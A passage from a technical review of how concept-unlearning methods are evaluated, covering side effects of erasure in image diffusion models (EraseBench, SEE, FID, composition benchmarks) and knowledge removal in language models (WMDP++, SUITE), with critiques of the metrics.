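$$s = a\,p + b\,(1-p)$$

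The measured change is therefore the real change in $p$ multiplied by $a-b$. On artistic styles, InternVL2.5 averaged a true positive rate of 82.5% and a false positive rate of 4.7%, so a real fall of 20 points would be measured as about 16. For Expressionism, Qwen2.5-VL had rates of 57.5% and 10.5%, so the same fall would be measured as about 9. An evaluator can correct for this by dividing the measured change by $a-b$ if the scorer has the same error rates on both models' pictures. The rates may differ if unlearning has distorted the pictures.

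An image can also be recognisable as a tiger even if the animal has five legs. To measure such distortions, Amara and colleagues used RAHF (Rich Automatic Human Feedback), a model trained on people's judgements of generated images. It produces an artifact score, an aesthetic score and a heatmap of the faulty areas. Higher is better for both scores, so a high artifact score means few visible distortions. They didn't apply RAHF to artistic styles because its documentation indicates that it wasn't trained to judge them.

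### EraseBench results

Amara and colleagues removed each target from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with five methods and report three measures of accuracy, with CLIP as the classifier.

- Efficacy is accuracy on the target, and lower is better.
- Generality is accuracy on the paraphrases, and lower is better.
- Sensitivity is accuracy on the similar concepts that should stay, and higher is better.

The paper's wording on generality is confusing. It describes the paraphrases as "non-erased" and praises Receler for "preserving accuracy" on them, but its results table marks lower scores as better, and Receler has some of the lowest. The table must be right, because a method that erases "cat" should also erase "kitten". "Sensitivity" is easy to misread too, because a high value means the method did little damage.

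| Model | Efficacy, objects (%) | Generality, objects (%) | Sensitivity, objects (%) | Sensitivity, artists (%) | Sensitivity, binomial pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.5 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 69.0 | 88.5 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 68.3 | 82.7 | 61.0 | 86.1 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 50.5 | 65.9 | 40.3 | 70.6 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 37.7 | 66.4 | 49.2 | 70.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 39.1 | 64.3 | 27.4 | 64.6 |
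| Receler | 8.1 | 20.0 | 65.4 | 22.8 | 57.5 |

UCE lost about 2 points on visually similar objects, while the other methods lost 19 to 21. Weaker removal explains only part of this gap. CLIP still recognised the target in 42% of UCE's pictures, compared with 8% of Receler's. But UCE also kept 61% accuracy on similar artists, compared with 49% for MACE, even though the two methods removed artists about equally well, with 21% and 20% of pictures still recognised.

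Receler did the most damage to similar artists, and it lowered sensitivity in the subset-superset group from 92.1% to 36.7%. This happened even though Receler penalizes changes outside the target's region of the image. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) calls the problem a "concept neighborhood gap". Limiting where an edit acts does not specify which concepts it should preserve, so it can still damage those that resemble the target.

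Individual neighbouring concepts can fare much worse than the average. After UCE removed "goat", accuracy on sheep fell from 99% to 37%, but accuracy on bighorn sheep only fell from 99% to 96%. When Receler removed "cat", accuracy on tigers fell from 100% to 27%. Accuracy on the unrelated controls, houses and hot-air balloons, stayed at 100% for every method.

The Gecko scores cover four targets (cat, goat, goldfish and Van Gogh) and 6,246 prompt-picture pairs. On prompts without the target, the original model scored 77.6%, UCE 74.3%, AdvUnlearn 68.6% and MACE 67.9%. All three drops were statistically significant. UCE did worse than AdvUnlearn when the scores included only questions about whether an object is present, in prompts for visually similar objects. On these questions, the original scored 89.0%, AdvUnlearn 83.1%, UCE 80.3% and MACE 67.1%.

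UCE also made the pictures look worse. After it removed "cat", the artifact score for similar animals fell from 87.7 to 72.4, slightly below the scores for MACE (73.5) and AdvUnlearn (74.6). The aesthetic score does not always reflect this kind of harm. When "lock" was the target, the artifact score fell by 6 to 19 points, depending on the method, but the aesthetic score did not fall.

To check the automatic scores, Amara and colleagues asked 11 people from their own institution to compare 50 pairs of pictures of non-target concepts. Each pair had one picture from the original model and one from the model edited with UCE, in random order. The participants preferred the original model's pictures for overall quality and saw fewer distortions in them. They also thought those pictures matched the prompt better, but this preference was weaker. Nine other people gave similar answers for AdvUnlearn.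 The groups were small, but their answers fit the other evidence that a model edited with UCE usually still draws the right thing, but less well than before.

### Protecting neighbours with the retain set

One way to try to protect neighbouring concepts is to add them to the retain set. Amara and colleagues tested this when removing "cat". Retaining unrelated concepts (house, elephant and boat) had not prevented distortions. They then added similar animals, such as tigers and panthers, one at a time. This helped, but the pictures were still worse than the original model's. As they added more similar animals, the model began to generate cats again.

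The evidence consists of sample pictures without scores, so it is unclear how many related concepts a method can protect before the target returns. The result is consistent with entanglement, because a model that must still draw tigers keeps much of what it needs to draw a cat.

Two other remedies had mixed results. Giving the method a broader concept to draw instead of the target, such as "Post-Impressionism" for Van Gogh, did not consistently improve results. Removing the paraphrases together with the target worked better, with an average artifact score of 78.3 for visually similar concepts, compared with 71.9 for removing the target alone and 71.4 for removing it along with unrelated concepts.

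The evaluator should keep some close neighbours of the target, such as the lynx, out of the retain set and use them only for testing. The evaluator should also remeasure removal strength after every change to the retain set, since the target may have come back.

### Adding size, colour and material

Users often specify an object's attributes as well as naming it, and SEE, the suite by Saha and colleagues, tests such prompts. It combines 79 everyday objects from COCO with a size (small, medium or large), a colour (red, green or blue) and a material (wooden, rubber or metallic). Each attribute can also be left out, which gives $4^3 = 64$ prompts per object and 5,056 in total. Each model generates four images per prompt, or 20,224 images.

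The grid makes it easy to measure how far apart two prompts are. "Edit distance" counts the attributes that need to be added, deleted or replaced to turn one prompt into the other, so "red car" and "small blue car" are two edits apart. Saha and colleagues also measured how similar the prompts' CLIP text vectors were. By both measures, accuracy fell more for prompts closer to the target.

The grid also has drawbacks. It includes prompts few people would write, such as a rubber giraffe or metallic broccoli, and the paper mentions no human screening. The paper names the fork, the bed and the toaster as the easiest objects to erase, but the scorer recognised them in only 37% to 38% of the unedited model's pictures, so there was little to remove.

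SEE divides its prompts according to the tree rule. If the target is "cup", the model should fail on all 64 cup prompts. The prompts for the other 78 objects form the preserve set, and accuracy on that set is called preserve accuracy. The suite covers two methods that EraseBench does not. RECE is a closed-form method that repeats its edit to remove vectors that could bring the target back, and SPM adds a small adapter to the model.

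| Model | Target accuracy (%) | Preserve accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.7 | 92.2 |
| UCE | 30.0 | 66.9 |
| RECE | 23.1 | 57.6 |
| MACE | 28.7 | 55.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7 | 54.9 |
| ESD | 32.8 | 53.9 |
| SPM | 34.4 | 53.3 |

These figures are for Stable Diffusion 1.4, as measured by CLIP. UCE again preserved the most, but even its model failed on a third of the prompts it should have handled. Removing "cup" with UCE, for example, lowered accuracy on wine glasses from 91% to 47%. Damage also seems to spread between objects that share an attribute. After the methods had removed "blue couch", none of the models could draw a blue chair, and after they had removed "green broccoli", none could draw a green handbag.

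The methods removed whole categories much less thoroughly. After each method was used to remove "vehicle", prompts for particular vehicles such as cars and bicycles still produced a vehicle more than 90% of the time. Unlearning can therefore damage concepts the model should keep even when it fails to remove most of the target category.

### Attributes that move to the wrong object

Saha and colleagues use the same grid to measure attribute leakage, in which an attribute of the target appears on another object. They prompt the model for two objects and give an attribute only to the target. For example, after removing "bench" from the model, they prompt it for "an image of a wooden bench and a bird", and the scorer checks whether the bird is wooden.

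Image models sometimes give an attribute to the wrong object even without unlearning. CLIP detected this error in 35% of pictures from the unedited model, 52% with UCE, and between 57% and 61% with the other five methods. The question-answering scorers gave similar results. Cross-attention maps show part of how this happens. In the original model, the word "wooden" acts mainly on the bench, but after the edit it acts on the bird.

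Leakage rates by attribute are available for UCE, RECE, MACE and SPM. With UCE, leakage rose from 55% to 67% for size, from 20% to 50% for colour and from 30% to 40% for material. Leakage for colour rose more than leakage for size with all four methods. Saha and colleagues conclude that size leaks the most because it has the highest rate after unlearning, but it also had the highest rate before.

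Size is hard to judge from a picture. If a couch disappears from a scene with a doughnut, the doughnut may fill the frame and be counted as "large" even though the word "large" had no effect on how it was drawn.

Some leakage may follow from successful removal. If a model can no longer draw the bench, "wooden" has nothing left to describe except the bird. To measure this effect, an evaluator could give the original model the same prompt with a nonsense word in place of "bench". Any leakage in the edited model beyond what the original model shows on that prompt would be damage caused by the edit to the weights.

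### Why UCE looks almost harmless in one suite

UCE lost 2 percentage points of accuracy in EraseBench and 25 in SEE. The table shows each method's loss in the three suites, measured on visually similar objects in EraseBench, the 100 closest words in HUB and the preserve set in SEE.

| Method | EraseBench | HUB | SEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 2 | 6 | 25 |
| MACE | 19 | 29 | 37 |
| ESD | 19 | 33 | 38 |
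| AdvUnlearn | 21 | not tested | 37 |

All four methods lost more in SEE than in EraseBench, by 17 points for AdvUnlearn, 18 for MACE, 19 for ESD and 23 for UCE. The similar differences suggest that most of the gap comes from the tests and only a small part is specific to UCE. Both suites used Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the model version does not explain the gap. Saha and colleagues also got almost the same preserve accuracy for UCE with versions 1.5 and 2.1.

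UCE would do well in any test whose neighbouring concepts were on its list of concepts to preserve, but neither paper says what was on that list. Sheep probably weren't on it in EraseBench, given how badly they fared. Different lists could explain the few extra points that UCE lost, but probably not the whole gap, because ESD has no such list and its loss still doubled from one suite to the other.

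CLIP's choice of labels can't explain the large loss in SEE, because UCE's preserve accuracy was 65% to 68% when measured with three question-answering models and 67% when measured with CLIP. But CLIP may have understated the loss in EraseBench. The loss there was 9 points when measured with Gecko's questions about object presence and 2 points when measured with CLIP, although Gecko's questions covered fewer targets.

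A different selection of animals could have made UCE look considerably worse. Amara and colleagues give separate results for nine neighbours of the cat, the goat and the seal, and with UCE these lost 14 points on average. The average loss across all 40 neighbours in the visual similarity group was 2 points, so if each counts equally, the other 31 must have gained about a point on average.

**Distance from the target.** SEE should have been the easier test, because most of its preserve set has little to do with the target. When the target is "cup", only six of the other 78 objects are kitchen items. If every prompt for those six failed and nothing else changed, preserve accuracy would fall by about 7 points, so most of the 25-point loss must come from objects in other categories. In EraseBench, by contrast, the houses and hot-air balloons were unaffected.

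**Attributes** are the most likely explanation for such widespread damage. In SEE, 63 of every 64 prompts contain at least one attribute, and so do some of the targets. Since UCE's edit also moves words that overlap with the target, removing "blue couch" could disturb any prompt containing "blue", which is a quarter of the suite. If all those prompts failed, the average would drop by about 23 points.

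HUB's results support this explanation for UCE, which lost only 6 points there. HUB's prompts are plain, and most of its targets are names like Pikachu that share few words with other prompts. But ESD and MACE lost about 30 points on the same prompts, so those methods can do a lot of damage even when the prompts have no attributes. One example in SEE also doesn't fit the explanation. After the methods removed "large bed", the models struggled to draw a red clock, which shares neither an attribute nor a category with the target.

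A small experiment could settle much of this for UCE. An evaluator would create four edited models by removing either "couch" or "blue couch", each with an empty preserve list and with "chair" on the list. Each edited model would generate 100 images each of a chair, a blue chair and a red chair, for a total of 1,200, and the original model would generate another 300. If attributes cause the damage, images of the blue chair should degrade most when the target is "blue couch". If the preserve list matters more, images of all three chairs should improve when "chair" is on it.

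## Testing composition and image quality after removal

Unlearning can also damage skills that have little to do with the target. A model that has unlearned "cat" might get worse at drawing a red book on a blue table. Evaluators measure how realistic the model's images are, usually with FID, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes as widely used. They can also test composition, which is how well the model combines the objects, attributes, positions and numbers in a prompt. The same model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

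### What FID computes

FID stands for Fréchet Inception Distance. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced it to compare generated images with real ones. The evaluator passes both sets through Inception-v3, an image classifier, and records 2,048 numbers for each picture from one of its last layers. These numbers, or features, describe what is in the picture. The evaluator then computes the features' mean and covariance (how much they vary, separately and together) for each set:

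$$\text{FID} = \lVert m - m_w \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2(CC_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $m$ and $C$ are the mean and covariance for the generated pictures, $m_w$ and $C_w$ are those for the real ones, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, FID would be the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Garbled pictures raise FID because they tend to shift the mean, and a model that keeps drawing the same scene raises it because its pictures have too little spread.

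The formula for FID doesn't include the prompts. Suppose an evaluator generates one picture for each of 10,000 COCO captions and then shuffles the pictures, so that almost every caption has the wrong one. FID stays the same, because the set of pictures hasn't changed. An unlearned model can therefore leave out half of what each prompt describes and keep a good FID, as long as it still produces a realistic mix of everyday scenes.

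FID has other weaknesses. *What FID Hides* (2026) points out that FID is zero whenever the two sets of image features have the same means and covariances, even if they differ in other ways. FID also depends on the number of images. In the same paper, the FID between two samples of real images was 24.3 with 2,000 images in each and 1.99 with 25,000, so only scores from equally large samples are comparable. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* reports that FID can get worse as the generated images improve if the real images are very varied. Some evaluators replace the real images with the original model's output, which measures how much the images have changed but not whether they have improved.

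FID can contradict human judgement. In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) showed people pairs of pictures from the image model Muse and a version stopped early to lower its quality. The raters preferred the full model in 92.5% of cases, but FID favoured the early-stopped one (18.42 against 21.40). The paper's alternative, CMMD, uses CLIP's features and agreed with the raters. But CMMD also compares two sets of pictures without taking into account which prompt produced each picture, so shuffling the pictures among the prompts would not change the score either.

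### Two composition benchmarks

Huang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *T2I-CompBench++*, provide 300 test prompts for each of eight skills.

| Skill | Example | Scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | a red flower and a yellow vase | question answering |
| Shape | a rectangular clock and a long bench | question answering |
| Texture | a rubber ball and a plastic bottle | question answering |
| 2D position | a girl on the left of a horse | object detector |
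| 3D position | a girl in front of a horse | object detector and depth estimate |
| Number | one pear and three knives | object detector |
| Non-spatial relation | someone wearing, holding or watching something | CLIP score |
| Complex | a room with a blue chair, a black table, and yellow curtains | average of the three types |

The first three skills test attribute binding, or giving each attribute to the right object. For the flower and the vase, the evaluator asks a question-answering model called BLIP two questions, "a red flower?" and "a yellow vase?", and multiplies the probabilities of a "yes". This score is strict, since two objects with a probability of 70% each give only 49%. The number score is more lenient, with half the marks for drawing the right kinds of object and half for drawing the right number of each.

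*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) uses 553 short prompts in six tasks: one object, two objects, counting, colour, position, and two objects with different colours. An object detector finds the objects and CLIP identifies their colours. An image passes only if it matches everything in the prompt. The results matched human annotators' verdicts 83% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 88% of the time. On counting, the detector-based score matched human judgments 22 percentage points more often than a CLIP score did.

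### Removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4

Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Erasure or Erosion?*, applied both benchmarks to models that had unlearned nudity. They tested 17 method variants on Stable Diffusion 1.4, including versions of ResAlign that favour preserving usefulness (ResAlign-u) and safety (ResAlign-s). They ran GenEval on only 12 of the variants and left out the task of generating two objects in different colours.

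The test of removal strength used 200 prompts from I2P, a collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. The original model scored 0%. All the removal scores are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests one picture per prompt, so a score of 99.5% probably means a single failure.

The evaluation excluded any composition prompt that named the target. Most of the remaining prompts are unrelated to nudity, but the position prompts in T2I-CompBench++ include men, women, girls and boys, and an edit that removes nudity could easily change how a model draws people. Scoring prompts with and without people separately would show how much of the damage extends to content unrelated to nudity.

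To measure damage close to the target, Komaei Koma and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite each of the 200 unsafe prompts without the nudity, so that "a naked man" became "a man". They used BLIP to score how well the pictures matched the new prompts. These rewrites are about as close to the target as an evaluator can get, because they keep everything else in the unsafe prompt. The test needs no list of related concepts, and it also exposes methods that block anything resembling an unsafe prompt, which would do perfectly on the original prompts but fail on the rewrites.

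The rewritten prompts need checking before use, because some may still suggest nudity without mentioning it. If the unlearned model draws something else for those prompts, it may be working as intended. An evaluator can run the rewrites through the original model and drop those that still produce nudity. The paper doesn't describe such a check.

The table gives the results for all 17 variants. The last three columns show the percentage change from the original model's scores, which were 0.273 on the rewrites, 0.321 on T2I-CompBench++ and 0.459 on GenEval.

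| Method | Target removed (%) | FID | Neutral rewrites | T2I-CompBench++ | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 17.87 | – | – | – |
| ResAlign-u | 100 | 18.49 | −11.4 | −2.8 | not tested |
| ResAlign-s | 100 | 18.66 | −41.4 | −5.7 | not tested |
| AdvUnlearn | 100 | 18.48 | −64.5 | −36.6 | −10.2 |
| SalUn | 100 | 22.97 | −74.4 | −48.2 | −70.2 |
| Scissorhands | 100 | 49.49 | −80.6 | −63.2 | −96.5 |
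| EraseDiff | 100 | 73.11 | −92.7 | −83.7 | −96.5 |
| ACE | 99.5 | 18.34 | −14.7 | 0.0 | +1.5 |
| RECE | 97.5 | 17.78 | −12.1 | −5.1 | not tested |
| Receler | 95.0 | 18.18 | −4.0 | −6.7 | −4.3 |
| UCE | 93.5 | 18.24 | −1.8 | +1.2 | −4.1 |
| EAP | 93.0 | 17.46 | −2.9 | −6.7 | −8.6 |
| SAFREE | 93.0 | 18.19 | −12.1 | −7.8 | not tested |
| ESD | 93.0 | 17.96 | −9.2 | −10.5 | −11.1 |
| MACE | 89.5 | 18.82 | −36.6 | −16.6 | −15.9 |
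| RACE | 84.5 | 19.10 | −22.4 | −14.9 | not tested |
| SPM | 59.0 | 18.04 | −2.9 | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| FMN | 32.0 | 17.71 | −6.6 | −3.5 | −5.4 |

### A good FID with broken composition

AdvUnlearn (ADV in the paper) would look like a success in an evaluation that used only removal strength and FID. It removed the target in every test, and FID rose only from 17.87 to 18.48. But its score on the neutral rewrites fell by 64.5%, from 0.273 to 0.097, and its mean composition score fell by 36.6%, from 0.321 to 0.203. ResAlign-u also removed the target in every test and had almost the same FID, 18.49, but its composition score fell by only 2.8%.

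AdvUnlearn did much worse on prompts with several objects than on prompts with one. On GenEval, it drew single objects as well as the original model did (0.931 against 0.925), and its score for one object in a given colour fell by 8%, but its score for two objects fell by 43%. On T2I-CompBench++, where the colour prompts name at least two objects, the colour score fell by 52%. Komaei Koma and colleagues noticed that the model often left out the first object in a prompt. This need not affect FID, because a picture of a brown dog can be realistic even if the prompt also asked for a green banana.

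This also explains much of the gap between AdvUnlearn's two composition results. AdvUnlearn did about as little damage as ESD on GenEval, but more than three times as much on T2I-CompBench++. Three of the five GenEval tasks in the experiment involve only one kind of object.

A good FID is especially weak evidence for AdvUnlearn, because its developers added its retain set to repair a poor FID.

FID detected the worst failures. Models edited with Scissorhands and SalUn often produced the same backgrounds, such as brick walls, whatever the prompt, and those edited with EraseDiff tended to produce a generic figure in the middle of the picture. Their FIDs ranged from 22.97 for SalUn to 73.11 for EraseDiff. A large rise in FID is therefore a useful warning, though serious damage can also occur when the rise is small.

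### Whether thorough removal has to damage composition

Komaei Koma and colleagues' results vary too much to support their conclusion that there is a "consistent trade-off" between removal and composition. Among the six variants that removed the target every time, scores on T2I-CompBench++ fell by between 2.8% and 83.7%. Among the nine that removed it in 84.5% to 99.5% of tests, those that removed it more often usually lost less. In this group, RACE and MACE removed the target least often and had the largest losses, about 15% and 17%, while ACE removed it most often and had no average loss.

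The paper also says that methods that preserve composition often fail to remove the target reliably. SPM fits this description, since it kept composition intact but removed the target in only 59% of tests, while UCE and ACE don't. Four methods (AdvUnlearn, SalUn, Scissorhands and EraseDiff) account for about three-quarters of the total loss on T2I-CompBench++, and the median loss across the 17 variants is only 6.7%.

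The neutral rewrites give better evidence of a trade-off. Every variant that removed the target in more than 95% of tests lost at least 11% on them, including ACE, which lost 14.7%. UCE lost only 1.8% with 93.5% removal, and Receler lost 4.0% with 95%. Compared with UCE, ResAlign-u suppressed the target in 13 more of the 200 pictures but lost almost 10 points more on the rewrites. Entanglement would explain this, because suppressing the last few nude images probably requires changing how the model draws people in general. But comparing 17 methods with different designs can't show that the loss is unavoidable. MACE removed less than UCE and still lost 36.6% on the rewrites, so a large loss can also come from the method.

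The removal test may be unfair to AdvUnlearn because it used ordinary prompts, and AdvUnlearn's training is meant to block adversarial ones as well. Some of the damage AdvUnlearn causes could come from building that resistance, which this experiment didn't measure. A fair comparison would use methods that remove the concept equally well under adversarial prompts.

An average change of zero can also hide losses. ACE's score for 2D position fell by 31%, while its texture score rose by 9%. UCE's score rose slightly on T2I-CompBench++ but fell by 24% on GenEval's two-object prompts.

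UCE's overall loss was small when the target was nudity, which shares no words with prompts like "a red flower and a yellow vase". Its colour score on T2I-CompBench++ fell by only 1.6%. This fits the idea that much of UCE's loss in SEE came from attributes in the targets, such as "blue" in "blue couch".

### Low baselines and unreliable scores

Stable Diffusion 1.4 was poor at composition even before unlearning. Its GenEval score for position was 0.033, or 13 correct pictures out of 400 if there were four per prompt, as the published figures suggest. On that assumption, the models unlearned with UCE, Receler, AdvUnlearn and SalUn each produced eight correct pictures. The paper reports a 38.5% drop for all four, even though SalUn's model had nearly collapsed and UCE's had not. With such a small baseline, the percentage changes for position are close to meaningless.

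Some patterns in the results probably come from the scoring methods. Komaei Koma and colleagues describe non-spatial relations as the most stable skill, with an average loss of 6.6%, but the benchmark scores this skill with CLIP, which gives moderate scores even to unrelated pictures. EraseDiff's colour score fell from 0.357 to 0.010, while its score on non-spatial relations fell from 0.308 to 0.197.

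The shape scores are also odd. They rose for 11 of the 17 variants, by as much as 18.5% for RECE, and there is no obvious reason why removing nudity would make a model better at generating objects of a given shape, such as rectangular clocks. The original model's shape score may have been low by chance. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so a change of 10% or even 20% in a single skill is weak evidence of improvement or harm. The losses of AdvUnlearn and the three collapsed models are too large and widespread for this uncertainty to matter much.

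The experiment also covers only one target, nudity, which is broad and involves people. The results may not carry over to a narrower target such as Pikachu or a painter's style.

### Results on newer image models

No one seems to have repeated the experiment with T2I-CompBench++ or GenEval on a newer model such as Flux or Stable Diffusion 3.5. In *eval-unlearn*, Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) released a shared test library for 12 methods. It includes TIFA, a question-answering test of composition, but is still built around Stable Diffusion 1.4. *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (2025) used a version of Flux, but with test prompts written by GPT-4o, citing a lack of established benchmarks.

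The limited evidence for newer models comes mostly from FID and CLIP scores and suggests that a method's side effects can change with the base model. When *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* used UCE to remove nudity from Flux, FID rose from 21.32 to 30.71, whereas it had risen by less than half a point on Stable Diffusion 1.4. EraseAnything left Flux's FID almost unchanged at 21.75, but in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) it lowered the CLIP score from 0.235 to 0.223.

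SalUn's results differ in the opposite direction, with its CLIP score falling on the older model but not on the newer one. On Stable Diffusion 3, *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports 92.75% removal for SalUn and a CLIP score slightly above the original model's (25.82 against 25.37). In the nudity experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.4, SalUn's CLIP score on separate neutral prompts fell by 19%. The two experiments used different targets and prompts, so the base model may not explain the difference. These scores also don't show whether the newer models can still combine objects correctly.

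A repeat on Flux would also need better scorers. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 23,000 human judgements of pictures from eight models. GenEval's automatic score was within about 3 points of the human score for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, but 10 points too low for Flux.1-dev and almost 18 too low for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for improving composition, used GPT-5.5 to recheck 227 pictures that GenEval had marked wrong, and 190 of them were rated as meeting the prompt. Errors this large could hide real damage or make harmless changes in appearance look like damage.

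The replacement benchmark, GenEval 2, has 800 prompts, each with 3 to 10 elements such as objects, attributes, relations and numbers. The best model got only 35.8% of prompts completely right according to human judges, so there is room for improvement. The benchmark's most useful feature for measuring side effects is its separate score for each element. A model that drops the first object from every prompt, as AdvUnlearn's model often did, would lose points for that object even if the rest of the picture were correct.

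## Testing safe questions close to the removed knowledge in language models

Evaluators usually measure unlearning in language models with two multiple-choice tests, WMDP for removal and MMLU for retention. If the target is hazardous biology, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions should fall to about 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Accuracy on MMLU should stay the same. Both tests are easy to run because the evaluator only has to check which letter from A to D the model assigns the highest probability.

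MMLU covers subjects from abstract algebra to clinical knowledge so, as with any broad test, its average score understates damage near the removed knowledge. A fall of $d$ points on a share $f$ of the questions lowers the average by only $f \times d$. If 2% of the questions concern safe microbiology and accuracy on them falls by 50 points, the average falls by 1 point, the same as if the model had lost one point in every subject.

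Some papers report MMLU's biology questions separately. This makes $f$ larger, but most school and college biology has little to do with pathogens. *PreUnlearn* (2026) sorts test questions into knowledge the model should lose, other knowledge from the same domain, and unrelated knowledge, so that a general average doesn't hide losses in the same domain. Even then, an average over a domain as broad as biology can hide a loss in virology.

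### Boundary questions in WMDP++

In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) extended WMDP with "boundary" questions, which are safe but technical and close to the knowledge being removed. Their benchmark, WMDP++, has 100 of these questions each for biology and cyber security. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 list 25 categories covered by the WMDP questions in each domain, then write four new multiple-choice questions per category. For biology, they asked for questions with the technical depth of WMDP, focused on topics such as mechanisms of action, evolutionary history and diagnosis, and ruled out protocols for producing or enhancing pathogens.

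The researchers tested five methods on two open models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. Besides RMU, ELM and NPO, they used SimNPO, which drops NPO's comparison with the original model, and OrthoGrad, which removes the part of each forgetting update that would interfere with the retain set. These are the biology results for Zephyr-7B.

| Model | WMDP biology (%) | MMLU (%) | MMLU biology only (%) | Boundary (%) |
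|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.9 | 58.7 | 72.0 | 98 |
| RMU | 31.7 | 57.6 | 69.2 | 47 |
| ELM | 26.6 | 52.8 | 46.3 | 28 |
| NPO | 25.3 | 42.3 | 37.4 | 26 |
| SimNPO | 45.6 | 47.4 | 60.1 | 67 |
| OrthoGrad | 30.7 | 52.7 | 57.7 | 36 |

RMU is the clearest case of hidden damage. It lowered the MMLU score by about 1 point and the score on MMLU's biology questions by 3, but it lowered boundary accuracy by 51 points. Anyone who saw only the first three columns would think that RMU had removed the target with almost no side effects.

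RMU on Zephyr-7B is also an exception. In the biology experiments, MMLU scores fell by 6 to 23 points in the other nine combinations of model and method, although Diamant and colleagues describe the scores as "largely stable". These drops did reveal damage but understated how bad it was near the target. With ELM on Llama-3-8B, for example, MMLU fell by 6 points and boundary accuracy by 52.

The exception matters because developers often tune a method until its MMLU score looks good. Diamant and colleagues did this for most of the models they unlearned, choosing the settings that lowered the WMDP score most for the least loss on MMLU. After such tuning, a good MMLU score is weak evidence that other knowledge survived.

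GPT-5.2 was supposed to write the boundary questions at PhD level, yet the original Zephyr-7B, which got 59% on MMLU, answered 98% of the biology ones correctly. Removing questions that the original models got wrong would explain this, but the paper's appendix describes no such step. Perhaps GPT-5.2 wrote wrong options that are easy to rule out. An evaluator can check by showing the original model the four options without the question. If it still scores far above the 25% expected by chance, the test partly measures skill at picking the option that stands out, and some of the 51 points may reflect the loss of that skill.

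No human expert checked the biology questions. Three language models judged whether each one was accurate, was harmless and required expertise, and one of these models, GPT-5.2, had written the questions. A human expert did check the cyber-security questions, and RMU had nearly the same effect there, lowering Zephyr-7B's score from 96% to 46%. Faulty biology questions are therefore unlikely to have caused most of the damage.

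However, some of the cyber-security questions may belong in the disputed group. GPT-5.2 was prompted to imitate the "attacker-mindset" of WMDP without being malicious, and to cover topics such as how memory corruption works. A developer who wants to stop attackers might be content for the model to lose some of this knowledge.

A hundred questions are enough to establish a fall of 51 points but too few to rank methods that score a few points apart. There are also only four questions per category, which is too few to tell which parts of biology were affected.

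### Four real topics in SUITE

Peleg and colleagues test much narrower targets with questions that require a written answer. Their benchmark, SUITE, covers the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. The topics are real, so they are entangled with other things the model knows. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that standard methods work better on isolated targets, such as the invented authors in TOFU.

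Each topic consists of 25 facts, for example that *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. The evaluator asks for each fact in several ways. A direct question names the disaster and asks for the detail, a reverse question gives the detail and asks for the disaster, and an indirect question identifies the event by something else, such as its date. A fact counts as forgotten only if no version of any question gets the model to produce it.

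SUITE tests what should stay with four kinds of question.

| Kind | What it shares with the target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | meaning, to varying degrees | the year of the shuttle *Challenger*'s first flight |
| Syntactic | sentence form | how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres |
| Lexical | words | the depth of Challenger Deep, in the Pacific |
| General knowledge | nothing in particular | the year of Julius Caesar's assassination |

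The semantic questions fall into 16 tiers of decreasing closeness to the removed topic. For the *Challenger* disaster, tier 0 covers the shuttle itself but not the disaster. Tier 1 covers the loss of the shuttle *Columbia*, tier 10 the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge and tier 15 the International Space Station. The Salem topic has no tier 0. Tiers 0 to 10 have 50 questions each, half for training and half for testing. Tiers 11 to 15 have 25 each, all for testing, so they measure the effect of unlearning on topics absent from the retain set.

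The researchers used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to draft the tiers and checked them by hand, but the order is debatable. Chernobyl is in tier 3 and the Apollo 11 mission is in tier 14, although Apollo 11 seems closer to a space shuttle than Chernobyl does. For the witch trials, tier 2 consists of places around the world named Salem, many of which share only a word with the target. Ripple curves, which plot loss against distance from the target, need a more consistent measure of that distance.

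### SUITE results after removing the *Challenger* disaster

In one experiment, Peleg and colleagues removed knowledge of the disaster from Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. They deliberately used a narrow retain set, with questions only from tiers 1 to 5, to imitate an older benchmark. They then tested the models on all the probes with new questions.

The methods include PDU, which treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem, and JensUn, which trains the model to refuse questions about the target. JensUn++ is the researchers' improvement on JensUn. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

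| Model | General knowledge | Tier 0 | Tiers 1–5 | Tiers 6–15 | Syntactic | Lexical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86 | 44 | 36 | 48 | 36 | 70 |
| Gradient difference | 64 | 0 | 14 | 19 | 6 | 42 |
| NPO | 85 | 16 | 21 | 38 | 26 | 58 |
| PDU | 87 | 12 | 24 | 34 | 20 | 64 |
| RMU | 84 | 0 | 38 | 45 | 34 | 56 |
| JensUn | 88 | 0 | 36 | 43 | 24 | 64 |
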